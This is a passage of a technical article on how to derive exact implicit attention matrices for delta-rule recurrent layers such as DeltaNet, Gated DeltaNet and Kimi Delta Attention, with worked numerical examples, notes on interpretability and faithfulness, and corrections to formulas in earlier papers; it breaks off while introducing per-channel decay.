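# Implicit attention matrices in delta-rule recurrent layers (DeltaNet and its successors)

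## The delta rule, linear attention and attention matrices

A delta-rule layer in a neural language model carries information from earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) to later ones through a fixed-size memory. At each token, the layer reads what the memory holds at that token's address, compares it with the token's content, and writes only the correction. DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention are delta-rule layers. Such layers now make up about three quarters of the layers that move information between tokens in several large models with downloadable weights.

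The remaining quarter of the layers usually use softmax attention, the standard mechanism of the transformer. A softmax layer computes a table of how much each token drew on each earlier token, which also helps people explain the model's behaviour. A delta-rule layer computes no such table, because everything passes through its memory, where the contributions of thousands of tokens overlap.

### What a softmax attention matrix shows

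A softmax attention layer computes three vectors from each token: a query q, which the token reads with; a key k, the address where other tokens can find it; and a value v, the content it offers. To produce the output at token i, the layer takes the dot product of q_i with the key of every token up to and including i, exponentiates the results and divides each by their sum:

w_ij = exp(q_iᵀk_j / √d) / Σ_{l≤i} exp(q_iᵀk_l / √d)

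o_i = Σ_{j≤i} w_ij v_j

Here d is the dimension of the key vectors. The weights w_ij are positive and each token's weights sum to one, so every output is a weighted average of value vectors. The attention matrix contains these weights, with a row for each reading token and a column for each source token. Entries above the diagonal are zero because no token can read from a later one. A layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, and each head has its own matrix.

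Interpretability researchers, who investigate what happens inside trained models, study these matrices because the model computes the weights explicitly, so no further method is needed to extract them. Suppose a model processes "Ana put the letter in the drawer and locked it", and in one head the row for "it" has 0.7 in the column for "drawer". Then 70% of the weight in that head's output at "it" falls on the value vector from "drawer". This weight is exact rather than estimated, but it doesn't measure how much the word "drawer" affects the model's final output. In the upper layers, the vector at "drawer" already contains information from other words, and later layers may not use the head's output.

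### Linear attention as a recurrence

Computing an explicit weight for every pair of tokens also makes softmax attention demanding in compute and memory. In a text of 100,000 tokens, there are about five billion pairs of a token and an earlier one. While generating text, the model must also store the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the KV cache, which grows with each new token.

Linear attention removes the exponential. The original version replaced it with a dot product of transformed queries and keys, and kept a denominator so that the weights still summed to one. As Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, explain, the denominator can cause numerical instability, and later work dropped it, often along with the transformation. The weight of token j at token t is then simply k_jᵀq_t, and a rearrangement becomes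 possible:

o_t = Σ_{j≤t} v_j (k_jᵀq_t) = (Σ_{j≤t} v_j k_jᵀ) q_t

The sum in the last bracket does not involve the query. The layer can therefore keep it as a running total, the state matrix S, and add one term per token:

S_t = S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ,  o_t = S_t q_t

Each term v_t k_tᵀ associates the key k_t with the value v_t. Multiplying the term by a query returns v_t scaled by the dot product of the query and k_t. The state has a fixed size, so each new token takes the same amount of computation however long the text is.

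Nothing in the recurrence looks like an attention matrix, but one is there. With the queries, keys, values and outputs stacked as the rows of Q, K, V and O, the same calculation for all tokens at once is

O = (QKᵀ ⊙ M) V

where M is the causal mask, with ones on and below the diagonal and zeros above it, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The causally masked QKᵀ is the attention matrix of linear attention. It is the simplest case of an implicit attention matrix: a table of token-to-token weights that comes from rewriting a recurrent layer's output as a weighted sum over earlier tokens. The layer can run from start to finish without forming it.

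Unlike softmax weights, its entries can be negative, and its rows need not sum to one. Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues (2026) compare softmax attention with four delta-rule designs in *Linear Attention Architectures*. They count the loss of normalisation, and of the sharp selection that the exponential gives, among the disadvantages of the linear form.

### Why correlated keys call for erasing

The larger problem is interference, because the running total only adds and has limited room. Keys with d entries allow at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so once a text has more than d tokens, some keys must overlap and a query for one value picks up parts of others. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024) call these "memory collisions" in *Gated Delta Networks*. In practice, contexts can be far longer than d. Qwen3.8-27B, a current open model from Alibaba's Qwen team, has delta-rule heads of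 dimension 128 and a native context of 262,144 tokens.

For example, let two tokens have keys k_1 and k_2 of length one, with a dot product of 0.6. After both writes, the linear attention state is v_1 k_1ᵀ + v_2 k_2ᵀ. A query equal to k_2 should return v_2 but returns v_2 + 0.6 v_1. If the two keys are identical, the query returns v_1 + v_2, which weights the old and new values equally. This could happen when a door is described as open early in a text and as shut later.

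The delta rule changes the update to

S_t = S_{t−1}(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and β_t, the write strength, is a number between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the token. The update amounts to a read, an erasure and a write. The layer reads the old content at the current key, S_{t−1}k_t. It erases a fraction β_t of that content by subtracting β_t (S_{t−1}k_t) k_tᵀ, and then writes the new value at the same address with the same strength. Collecting the terms gives an equivalent form in which the correction is explicit:

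S_t = S_{t−1} + β_t (v_t − S_{t−1}k_t) k_tᵀ

When β_t = 0, the memory does not change. When β_t = 1 and the key has length one, the new value fully replaces the old value stored under that key. Values of β_t between 0 and 1 leave a blend of the two. The matrix I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ, which multiplies the old state, is the transition matrix. For a key of length one, it multiplies the memory's component along k_t by 1 − β_t and leaves the perpendicular components unchanged.

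In the two-token example with both write strengths at 1, the layer reads 0.6 v_1 at k_2 before writing, so it writes v_2 − 0.6 v_1. A query equal to k_2 then returns exactly v_2. However, this correction is exact only for the newest key. A query equal to k_1 returns 0.64 v_1 + 0.6 v_2, whereas linear attention would return v_1 + 0.6 v_2. Token 2 therefore still contributes to the output at k_1, and writing it has also removed part of v_1.

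The example also shows that the linear-attention matrix, the masked QKᵀ, does not give the correct weights for a delta-rule layer. For a query equal to k_2, its entry for token 1 is 0.6, but the true weight of v_1 in the output is zero because the second token's write cancelled it. Reading QKᵀ as an attention pattern would therefore suggest a connection that does not exist. The correct weights must account for the erasures, and there is an exact matrix that does this.

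The delta rule is the Widrow–Hoff rule of 1960, known in signal processing as the least-mean-squares algorithm. Yang and colleagues describe the state matrix S as a small model that is trained as the layer processes its input. Each update is one step of gradient descent on the squared error ½‖S k_t − v_t‖², with β_t as the learning rate. Linear attention instead takes a step on the loss −⟨S k_t, v_t⟩, whose gradient does not depend on how close S k_t already is to v_t. A linear-attention layer therefore writes a key–value pair at full strength even when the state already stores it. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuitive explanation of why linear attention is worse at recalling information from its context.

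### From DeltaNet to current open models

Schlag and colleagues introduced DeltaNet in 2021, and it beat ordinary linear attention on synthetic recall tasks and in small language models. Their training algorithm processed tokens one at a time, which made poor use of the parallel hardware that large models depend on. In 2024 Yang and colleagues used the WY representation, a compact way of writing a product of many transition matrices, to process blocks of tokens in parallel. They trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, and it outperformed two strong recurrent models, Mamba and gated linear attention. Hybrids that included some ordinary attention layers also outperformed transformer baselines.

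Gated DeltaNet followed the same year. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh argued that DeltaNet cannot quickly clear its memory when the subject changes, because it edits one address at a time. They added a decay gate α, a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks the whole memory before each update. In their tests of 1.3-billion-parameter models, DeltaNet scored 18.6 at finding a number hidden in 4,000 tokens of text and Gated DeltaNet scored 92.2. The gate also has a drawback, since on a simpler pass-key test at 8,000 tokens DeltaNet scored 98.8 and Gated DeltaNet 91.8. Among later variants, Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), from the Chinese company Moonshot, gives each key channel its own decay, and Gated DeltaNet-2 separates the strength of erasing from the strength of writing.

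These layers have since moved from research models into production, nearly always mixed with attention. The table gives the layer counts for open-weight models. The counts for Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear come from Raschka, a writer on model architectures. Raschka also covers the two K3 models in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* and Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash in *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*. Moonshot reports the same split for K3 in its model card, *Kimi K3*. The layout of Qwen3.8-27B comes from Qwen's model card.

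| Model | Delta-rule layers | Attention layers | Delta-rule share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B-A3B | 36 Gated DeltaNet | 12 | 75% |
| Qwen3.5 397B-A17B | 45 Gated DeltaNet | 15 | 75% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 48 Gated DeltaNet | 16 | 75% |
| Kimi Linear | 20 KDA | 7 | 74% |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 69 KDA | 24 | 74% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | 69 KDA | 24, sparse | 74% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 34 KDA | 11, sparse | 76% |

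Alibaba has kept the design in its newest generation. Qwen4-Max, available through Alibaba's cloud, combines Gated DeltaNet with sparse attention, according to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations* (Deutscher, 2026). On December 4, 2026, Alibaba released the weights of a smaller model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, which also combines linear and sparse attention, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). Other developers build similar hybrids without the delta rule. For instance, Nemotron 3 uses Mamba-2 layers, which decay their memory but do not correct it.

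The explicit attention matrices in these models capture only a small part of how information moves between tokens. Qwen3.8-27B has 16 attention layers with 24 query heads each, which gives 384 matrices. Its 48 Gated DeltaNet layers have 48 value heads each, for a total of 2,304 heads that produce no explicit attention matrix. Sparse attention reduces the coverage further. In K3.1 Pro, as Raschka notes, each query in the 24 attention layers attends to at most 2,048 selected positions, although the model family is built for contexts of a million tokens.

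### Attribution, faithfulness and the deletion test

People read attention matrices to explain outputs. An attribution gives each input token a score for how much it contributed to a given output. The crudest method uses one row of an attention matrix as the scores. Other methods include combining matrices across layers and following gradients back from the output to the input.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an attribution matches the effect on the output of changing or removing the tokens. It is separate from plausibility, since scores that highlight the words a human reader would pick may still be unfaithful if the model reached its answer in another way.

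A deletion test measures faithfulness directly. Suppose a model reads a paragraph and answers "Lisbon" with probability 0.9. The tester removes the tokens one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and reruns the model after each removal to get the new probability of "Lisbon". If the probability drops sharply after two or three removals, the ranking found tokens the answer depended on. If it falls no faster than when tokens are removed in random order, the scores carried no useful information about that answer. A known weakness of the test is that a paragraph with missing tokens may be unlike anything in the training data, so some of the drop may come from the damage itself. Testers therefore compare several attribution methods under the same removals and give little weight to any single result.

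Whether delta-rule layers can be interpreted the way people have interpreted softmax attention depends on two questions. The first is whether such a layer has a matrix of token-to-token weights comparable to an attention pattern, given that every token may erase part of what earlier tokens wrote. The second is whether explanations built on that matrix are faithful. An exact matrix would not settle the second question, because its weights depend on the keys, write strengths and gates of one particular run, and removing a token from the input can change all of these.

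## Deriving a token-to-token matrix from the recurrence

The output of a DeltaNet layer is a weighted sum of the value vectors of the tokens so far. In the update S_t = S_{t−1}(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ, each value enters the memory once, through the last term, and the layer then only multiplies it by numbers that come from keys, write strengths and queries. With those held fixed, the output is linear in the values, so each pair of tokens has one exact weight.

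We can calculate the weights either by following each value through all later erasures or by inverting one triangular matrix, as training code does. The derivation below uses both methods for a single DeltaNet head with no decay gates and an initially empty memory.

### Following one value through the memory

Writing out the first three states shows the pattern:

S_1 = β_1 v_1 k_1ᵀ

S_2 = β_1 v_1 k_1ᵀ (I − β_2 k_2 k_2ᵀ) + β_2 v_2 k_2ᵀ

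S_3 = β_1 v_1 k_1ᵀ (I − β_2 k_2 k_2ᵀ)(I − β_3 k_3 k_3ᵀ) + β_2 v_2 k_2ᵀ (I − β_3 k_3 k_3ᵀ) + β_3 v_3 k_3ᵀ

Token j contributes β_j v_j k_jᵀ, and every later token multiplies that contribution by its own transition matrix. Let P_{j+1→i} be the product of the transition matrices of tokens j+1 to i, in that order from left to right, or the identity when j = i. Then

S_i = Σ_{j≤i} β_j v_j k_jᵀ P_{j+1→i}

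and reading the memory with the query q_i gives

o_i = S_i q_i = Σ_{j≤i} (β_j k_jᵀ P_{j+1→i} q_i) v_j

The expression in brackets is a single number, the weight of token j's raw value in the output at token i. These numbers are the entries of the delta-rule matrix A:

A_ij = β_j k_jᵀ P_{j+1→i} q_i for j ≤ i, and 0 for j > i

The formula is easiest to understand from right to left, starting with the query q_i. The transition matrix of token i removes a fraction β_i of the query's component along k_i, the matrix of token i−1 then does the same along k_{i−1}, and so on back to token j+1. The dot product of the resulting vector with k_j is then scaled by β_j. Linear attention uses the same query for every key, whereas DeltaNet uses a query that has been reduced by the writes after token j.

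This also limits the size of the weights. Yang and colleagues normalise keys and queries to length one, and a transition matrix with β between 0 and 1 never makes a vector longer. The trimmed query therefore has length at most one, and A_ij lies between −β_j and β_j. A token that writes with strength 0.1 cannot have a weight larger than 0.1 in any later output of that head, however well its key matches the query.

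### Pseudo-values and the triangular matrix

The entry formula needs a separate product of transition matrices for every pair of tokens. A shorter route starts from the other form of the update, S_t = S_{t−1} + β_t (v_t − S_{t−1}k_t) k_tᵀ, in which each token adds one outer product to the memory. The vector that token t adds at its key is

u_t = β_t (v_t − S_{t−1}k_t)

Yang and colleagues call u_t a "pseudo" value, because it takes the place that v_t has in linear attention. It is the correction that the token actually writes. In these terms the memory is a plain sum again, S_t = Σ_{i≤t} u_i k_iᵀ, with no transition matrices in it. Putting this sum in place of S_{t−1} removes the state from the definition:

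u_t = β_t (v_t − Σ_{i<t} u_i (k_iᵀk_t))

The proof is by induction. After the first token, the memory is β_1 v_1 k_1ᵀ, so u_1 = β_1 v_1. If the memory before token t is Σ_{i<t} u_i k_iᵀ, reading it at k_t returns Σ_{i<t} u_i (k_iᵀk_t). The update then adds u_t k_tᵀ, with u_t as above, so the memory after token t is Σ_{i≤t} u_i k_iᵀ.

Each pseudo-value still depends on all the earlier ones. Moving the sum to the left-hand side gives one linear equation per token:

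u_t + Σ_{i<t} β_t (k_tᵀk_i) u_i = β_t v_t

Now stack the pseudo-values as the rows of U and the raw values as the rows of V. Let L be the matrix with β_t k_tᵀk_i in row t and column i below the diagonal, and zeros everywhere else. In the usual notation, L = tril(diag(β)KKᵀ, −1), where tril(·, −1) keeps only the entries strictly below the diagonal and diag(β) has the write strengths on its diagonal. The equations for all tokens together are

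(I + L) U = diag(β) V

*ReWY* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training delta-rule layers faster, describes each entry of L as the effect of an earlier token's correction on a later token's prediction. The prediction is what the memory returns for the later token's key before that token writes. The effect is large when the two keys overlap and the later token writes strongly.

The matrix I + L has ones on its diagonal and zeros above it, so it has an inverse whatever the keys are. Solving for U gives

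U = TV, with T = (I + tril(diag(β)KKᵀ, −1))⁻¹ diag(β)

T depends on the keys and write strengths but not on the values or queries. Because the memory is a sum of outer products u_i k_iᵀ, the readout is that of linear attention with U in place of V:

O = (QKᵀ ⊙ M) U = (QKᵀ ⊙ M) T V

The matrix that multiplies the raw values is therefore

A = (QKᵀ ⊙ M) T

This matrix equals the one with entries β_j k_jᵀ P_{j+1→i} q_i, because both give the correct output for any set of values and neither depends on the values. If token j's value is 1 and all the other values are 0, the outputs are column j of the matrix, so the two matrices must agree in every column. Simon writes out the inductions and the step to the triangular system line by line in the blog post *Chunkwise Gated Delta Rule*.

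### The WY representation and the UT transform

Training code uses the same algebra for a slightly different purpose. It processes a text in chunks, usually of 64 or 128 tokens, and each chunk after the first starts with a memory full of earlier material. To carry that memory to the end of the chunk, the code has to multiply it by every transition matrix in the chunk. The WY representation of their product is

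(I − β_1 k_1 k_1ᵀ)(I − β_2 k_2 k_2ᵀ) ⋯ (I − β_n k_n k_nᵀ) = I − Σ_{t≤n} w_t k_tᵀ

w_t = β_t (k_t − Σ_{i<t} w_i (k_iᵀk_t))

This, too, follows by induction. Suppose the product of the first n−1 factors equals the identity minus a sum of n−1 outer products. Multiplying by the last factor creates new terms that all end in k_nᵀ, and collecting them gives w_n. The code can then store n pairs of vectors instead of a full matrix for every token.

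The WY representation shows that such vectors exist, but its recursion computes them one at a time, which is slow on parallel hardware, so the UT transform computes them all at once by solving a triangular system. The recursion for w is the same as the one for u, with keys in place of values, so the same matrix T gives both U = TV and W = TK.

When the memory starts empty, computing A requires only the u vectors. When there is an incoming state S, the w vectors are also needed, because token t then writes the correction u_t − S w_t. The U that training code computes inside a chunk therefore holds the true pseudo-values only for the first chunk of a text.

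Both tools come from numerical linear algebra, where least-squares and eigenvalue calculations involve multiplying many Householder reflections together. A Householder reflection mirrors a vector across the plane perpendicular to a unit vector k, and its matrix is I − 2kkᵀ. Bischof and Van Loan published the WY representation in 1987 so that computers could apply many reflections through a few large matrix multiplications. In 1989, Schreiber and Van Loan published a version that takes less storage.

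The name "UT transform" comes from *Accumulating Householder Transformations, Revisited* (Joffrain, Low and colleagues, 2006). They found that the triangular matrix in the compact form of a product of Householder reflections is the inverse of one that can be written down directly from the dot products of the reflection vectors. They then learned that Walker had published the idea in 1988 and Puglisi had rediscovered it in 1992, and they republished it because few numerical analysts seemed to know of it. Walker wanted to run the calculation in parallel on distributed-memory machines, and DeltaNet uses it for a similar reason.

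A DeltaNet transition matrix is a reflection only if β = 2. When β is between 0 and 1, the matrix shrinks vectors along one direction instead of flipping them. The algebra still works, and Joffrain and colleagues state their first theorem without requiring true reflections, although they do not use the extra generality. The theorem assumes linearly independent vectors, but the keys cannot be linearly independent when a text has more tokens than the keys have dimensions. However, independence is needed only to make the triangular matrix unique, and the induction above does not rely on it.

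The older paper uses T for the triangular matrix before inversion, while the DeltaNet literature uses it for the inverse, including the write strengths. When all write strengths are above zero, the DeltaNet matrix is T = (diag(1/β) + tril(KKᵀ, −1))⁻¹, and the matrix inside the outer parentheses is the older paper's T.

The WY form is still used in current models. Zhang and colleagues treat it as the standard way to compute the layers in Kimi Linear and Qwen3-Next. Their improvement reduces part of the gradient calculation from seven matrix products to three without changing the layer's outputs.

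### Three tokens worked by hand

In this example, three tokens have two-dimensional keys k_1 = (1, 0), k_2 = (0.6, 0.8) and k_3 = (0, 1), and write strengths 1, 0.5 and 1. Each key has length one. The keys k_1 and k_3 are perpendicular, and k_2 has a dot product of 0.6 with k_1 and 0.8 with k_3.

The matrix L has two entries that are not zero: 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 in row 2, column 1, and 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 in row 3, column 2. Inverting I + L and multiplying each column by its token's write strength gives

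```
T =  [  1      0     0 ]
     [ −0.3    0.5   0 ]
     [  0.24  −0.4   1 ]
```

The rows of T are recipes for the pseudo-values:

u_1 = v_1

u_2 = 0.5 v_2 − 0.3 v_1

u_3 = v_3 − 0.4 v_2 + 0.24 v_1

Let the query at token 3 be (1, 0), the same direction as the first key. Its dot products with the three keys form the row (1, 0.6, 0). Multiplying this row by T gives the third row of A, whose weights are 1 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.82 for token 1, 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for token 2, and 0 for token 3.

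Let the query at token 2 be (0, 1). Its dot products with the first two keys are 0 and 0.8. Token 1 gets weight 0.8 × (−0.3) = −0.24 and token 2 gets weight 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the second row of A is (−0.24, 0.4, 0). The last entry is zero because token 3 comes after the query.

The recurrence leads to the same numbers. After token 1, the memory is S_1 = v_1 (1, 0), where the bracket is a row vector. Token 2 reads this memory at its own key and finds 0.6 v_1. It writes half the difference between v_2 and what it found, which is 0.5 v_2 − 0.3 v_1, at the address (0.6, 0.8). The memory is now

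S_2 = v_1 (0.82, −0.24) + v_2 (0.3, 0.4)

and the query (0, 1) returns −0.24 v_1 + 0.4 v_2. Token 3 finds exactly that at its key. Since its write strength is 1, it replaces all of it with v_3:

S_3 = v_1 (0.82, 0) + v_2 (0.3, 0) + v_3 (0, 1)

The query (1, 0) returns 0.82 v_1 + 0.3 v_2, as the matrix predicted.

The weight of −0.24 comes entirely from token 2's correction. Token 1's original write contributes nothing, because its key is perpendicular to the query at token 2. As part of its correction, token 2 wrote −0.3 v_1 to cancel some of v_1 at the address k_2. Since k_2 has a component of 0.8 along the query, the output at token 2 includes 0.8 × (−0.3 v_1) = −0.24 v_1.

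The mask has to be applied before the multiplication by T, as the example also shows. Without the mask, the query at token 2 has dot products 0, 0.8 and 1 with the three keys, and multiplying this row by T gives (0, 0, 1). Masking the row afterwards leaves only zeros, because the multiplication has already applied token 3's erasure to the output at token 2.

### The matrix in the DeltaNet paper

Yang and colleagues give both the entry formula and the matrix formula in a short passage on the "fully parallel form" of DeltaNet, in which a single matrix acts on the raw values of the whole text. They do not train with this form because the computation needed for the inverse grows with the cube of the text's length. They add that the matrix "could be of interest to the interpretability study for RNNs" (recurrent neural networks) and cite two papers that define implicit attention matrices for Mamba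 and related models, but do not take the idea further.

The paper's entry formula, A_ij = k_jᵀ P_{j+1→i} q_i, is missing the write strength β_j. The paper's unrolled recurrence has β_j in front of each v_j k_jᵀ, and its matrix T ends in diag(β). In the three-token example, the printed formula gives 0.6 for token 2 in the third row, while the matrix formula and the recurrence both give 0.3. Leaving out β_j would badly distort an attention-style picture of the layer. A token with a write strength of 0.02 would appear with fifty times its real weight, and a token that wrote nothing could still seem important.

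The write strength is also easy to miss in the code listing at the end of the same paper, where the variable T contains only (I + L)⁻¹ and the code multiplies the values by β beforehand. The layer's outputs are correct, but multiplying the masked QKᵀ by T gives weights for the scaled values β_j v_j, not for v_j.

*Log-Linear Attention* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also writes DeltaNet as one attention-like matrix acting on V, setting every β to 1 to shorten the notation. The main formula is correct for that case. However, a footnote giving the general recurrence omits β from the write term, and a summary table gives the mask inside the inverse the wrong sign, so the formula adds overlaps instead of subtracting them. A numerical comparison with the correct recurrence would reveal both errors.

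### Weights on corrections and weights on values

The derivation has produced two exact descriptions of the same output. In O = (QKᵀ ⊙ M)U, the weights are plain dot products of queries and keys, and they apply to pseudo-values. In O = AV, they apply to raw values. The rows for the three-token example are quite different:

| Reading token | Weights on u_1, u_2, u_3 | Weights on v_1, v_2, v_3 |
|---|---|---|
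| Token 2, query (0, 1) | 0, 0.8, 0 | −0.24, 0.4, 0 |
| Token 3, query (1, 0) | 1, 0.6, 0 | 0.82, 0.3, 0 |

The masked QKᵀ takes much less compute, and it shows which writes the query retrieves from memory. But a write at token 2 can also contain content from token 1. In the first row of the table, v_1 is in the output with a weight of −0.24, inside u_2, even though the weights on pseudo-values make the output look unrelated to token 1.

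*Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2025) makes a related point from the opposite direction, starting from ordinary attention, where the stored values are independent of each other. If each token instead stores its value minus what the earlier entries already return at its key, the result is DeltaNet with β = 1. The stored vectors are then no longer independent, and the pseudo-value at token 500 can contain a bit of each of the 499 values before it. The columns of the masked QKᵀ therefore correspond to the tokens where corrections were written. Only A shows whose values are in the output, which is what people usually want to learn from an attention pattern.

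The two descriptions can attribute the same content to different tokens. Suppose a text states a fact twice, and the layer computes the same key k and value v both times, with β = 1. At the second token, the state already returns v for k, so the correction is zero. A query equal to k then returns v. In terms of pseudo-values, this output comes entirely from the first token, since u_1 = v and u_2 = 0. In terms of raw values, the weights are 0 for the first token and 1 for the second, because the second update formally erases the old v and writes the new one. Both descriptions are algebraically correct, but the second token has full weight in A even though its write didn't change the state.

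### A sum over chains of tokens

The inverse in T hides a lot of detail about how a weight comes about. It can be written out as a series:

(I + L)⁻¹ = I − L + L² − L³ + ⋯

The series is finite. L has entries only below the diagonal, so each further multiplication pushes them at least one step further down, and for a text of N tokens L^N is zero. *When Good Enough Is Optimal* (2026), a paper from Qualcomm AI Research on running Gated DeltaNet on phone chips, uses this series and writes each power as a sum over increasing sequences of token positions. The same can be done for A. Each term in A_ij corresponds to a chain of tokens that starts at j, moves forward through some tokens t_1 < t_2 < ⋯ < t_n, none later than i, and ends with the query at i:

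(−1)ⁿ β_j (k_jᵀk_{t_1}) β_{t_1} (k_{t_1}ᵀk_{t_2}) β_{t_2} ⋯ β_{t_n} (k_{t_n}ᵀq_i)

The chain with no tokens in between is β_j k_jᵀq_i, the weight that linear attention would give if it also had write strengths. A chain through one token subtracts what that token erased. A chain through two tokens adds something back, because the second token partly erased the first one's correction. If all the dot products are positive, the signs keep alternating as the chain gets longer.

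In the three-token example, the weight of token 1 in the output at token 3 is a sum over four chains. Token 3 can itself be part of a chain because each token writes to the memory before it reads. The direct chain contributes 1, and the chain through token 2 alone contributes −(0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6) = −0.18. The two chains that include token 3 contribute 0 because its key is perpendicular to the query, so the total weight is 0.82.

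Each token after j, up to and including i, is either in a chain or not, so A_ij is a sum over 2^(i−j) chains. The 4 chains at a distance of 2 tokens are manageable, but there are 1,048,576 at a distance of 20 and about 10³⁰ at 100.

A single delta-rule head has a million paths between two tokens 20 positions apart. This is a problem for one common style of circuit analysis, which tries to explain a behaviour by a small set of model components and the connections between them. Researchers who do this for transformers often list the paths by which information can get from one token to another, measure each path, and keep the few that matter. In a softmax layer, each head has one direct path between two tokens, and the number of paths grows only when several layers are combined.

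Individual chains can have large weights even when their sum is zero. Suppose 21 consecutive tokens all have the same key, every write strength is 1, and the last token's query equals that key. Each of the 1,048,576 chains from the first token to the last then has a weight of exactly 1 or −1, the largest magnitude possible. Half are positive and half are negative, so the first value contributes nothing to the last token's output. This is correct because later tokens have completely overwritten that value.

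Cancellation also matters when the keys hardly overlap. Suppose the dot products between different keys, and between the query and every key, are all 0.05, again with write strengths of 1. At a distance of 20, the direct chain contributes 0.05. The 20 chains through one token contribute −0.0025 each, which together cancel the direct chain. The 190 chains through two tokens add back about 0.024. The sum settles near its true value of 0.018 only after chains through four or five tokens are included, and it has more than 20,000 terms once those through five are counted. Dropping every chain below some threshold would give the wrong answer here, because it would keep the direct chain but remove the many small ones that offset it.

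Measurements on production models show the same pattern, although their triangular matrices also include decay gates. *When Good Enough Is Optimal* reports that when Qwen3-Next processed 100 samples of Wikipedia text in chunks of 64 tokens, some powers of the triangular matrix had entries above 65,504, the largest number that the 16-bit format FP16 can hold. But the entries of the inverse never exceed 1 in absolute value, so terms in the tens of thousands must cancel almost perfectly. For plain DeltaNet, this bound follows from the same argument that bounded A_ij. *Fast and Stable Triangular Inversion for Delta-Rule Linear Transformers* (Sobczyk, Gottardo and colleagues, 2026) proves it for Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention.

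The Qualcomm researchers also tried keeping only the short chains by stopping the series after the third power. In FP16 arithmetic, the result's signal-to-noise ratio averaged 42 decibels, which is good, but the worst case was −51 decibels, where the error had over 100,000 times the power of the correct matrix. They needed two further correction steps to make the method usable. Summarizing a head by its short chains could therefore be accurate on most texts and useless on a few, and the short chains alone would not be enough to identify those few.

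Rounding errors in these cancellations can ruin a model's accuracy. Sobczyk and colleagues compared several ways of computing the inverse and classed one of them, summing the series by repeatedly squaring L, as unstable. In their tests on Qwen3.6, an unstable inversion method cut the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 76.1% to 0.2%.

A can still be computed directly, because solving the triangular system sums all the chains without listing them. Analysts should therefore treat A_ij as a single connection rather than try to split it into paths. They can still measure how much one intermediate token m contributes by setting β_m alone to zero. This removes every chain that passes through m and so subtracts their total contribution from A_ij. In the three-token example, setting β_2 to zero raises the weight of token 1 at token 3 from 0.82 to 1, so the chains through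 token 2 contribute −0.18. For longer texts, these totals cannot be added across tokens, because one chain usually passes through several of them.

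## Decay gates, multiple erasures per token and the rest of the layer

Current models rarely use plain DeltaNet. Their delta-rule layers also decay the memory, and newer designs change how a token erases or let it write more than once. Most of these variants still have an exact implicit attention matrix because of the shape of the state.

The state matrix has one row per value entry and one column per key entry. After DeltaNet writes a value to the state, it only multiplies the state from the right, which mixes columns and treats every entry of the value alike. If any other transition matrix F_t replaced I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ, the weight of token j at token i would be β_j k_jᵀF_{j+1}⋯F_i q_i, which is still a single number. The weight splits into several numbers only if the layer treats the entries of a value differently or a token writes several values.

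### Gated DeltaNet

Gated DeltaNet multiplies the old state by a decay gate α_t, one number per token and head:

S_t = α_t S_{t−1}(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

As *SWGDN* (2026), a paper on combining these layers with sliding-window attention, points out, the layer compares the new value with the memory after the decay. The correction is therefore u_t = β_t(v_t − α_t S_{t−1}k_t). Let Γ_ij be the product of the gates after token j up to token i, with Γ_ii = 1 and zeros above the diagonal. Each correction enters at full strength and then fades, so the memory is S_t = Σ_{i≤t} Γ_ti u_i k_iᵀ. Substituting this sum into the definition of u_t, as in the ungated case, gives

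(I + tril(diag(β)(KKᵀ ⊙ Γ), −1)) U = diag(β) V

The readout is O = (QKᵀ ⊙ Γ)U, and the delta-rule matrix is

A = (QKᵀ ⊙ Γ)(I + tril(diag(β)(KKᵀ ⊙ Γ), −1))⁻¹ diag(β)

Γ appears twice because decay weakens both what a query finds and what a later token has to correct.

There is also a shorter form. Since α_t is a single number, it moves out of the product of transition matrices, and every entry becomes

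A_ij = Γ_ij × (the ungated weight)

where the ungated weight comes from the same queries, keys and write strengths with all gates set to 1. In the three-token example, let α_2 = 0.8 and α_3 = 0.5. Then Γ_31 = 0.4 and Γ_32 = 0.5, so the third row changes from (0.82, 0.3, 0) to (0.328, 0.15, 0). Running the recurrence gives the same numbers.

This factorisation separates two reasons why an old token may have a small weight. Either the gates have decayed the whole memory since the token was written, which shows up in Γ_ij, or later tokens have overwritten its address, which shows up in the ungated weight. The factorisation also tightens the earlier bound on each weight's magnitude to β_j Γ_ij.

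Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh derive the same triangular system, but their printed output formula uses the plain causal mask M where it should use Γ. With M, the example's third row would be (0.856, 0.3, 0), which more than doubles the weight of token 1.

If all the keys are perpendicular, KKᵀ is zero below the diagonal and the inverse is the identity. Then A = (QKᵀ ⊙ Γ) diag(β), which is gated linear attention, as in Mamba-2, with each value scaled by its write strength. Write strengths that are small in total lead to the same matrix, because the erasure terms contain at least two factors of β. Individually small write strengths can still add up to substantial erasure. Suppose 1,000 later tokens have the same key as the first token and each writes with strength 0.01. With no decay, they leave 0.99^1000 of the first token's weight, or about 0.004%, while gated linear attention would leave all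 of it.

### A separate decay for each key channel

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, introduced Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), in which α_t is a vector with one decay factor for each entry, or channel, of the key:

S_t = S_{t−1} Diag(α_t)(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

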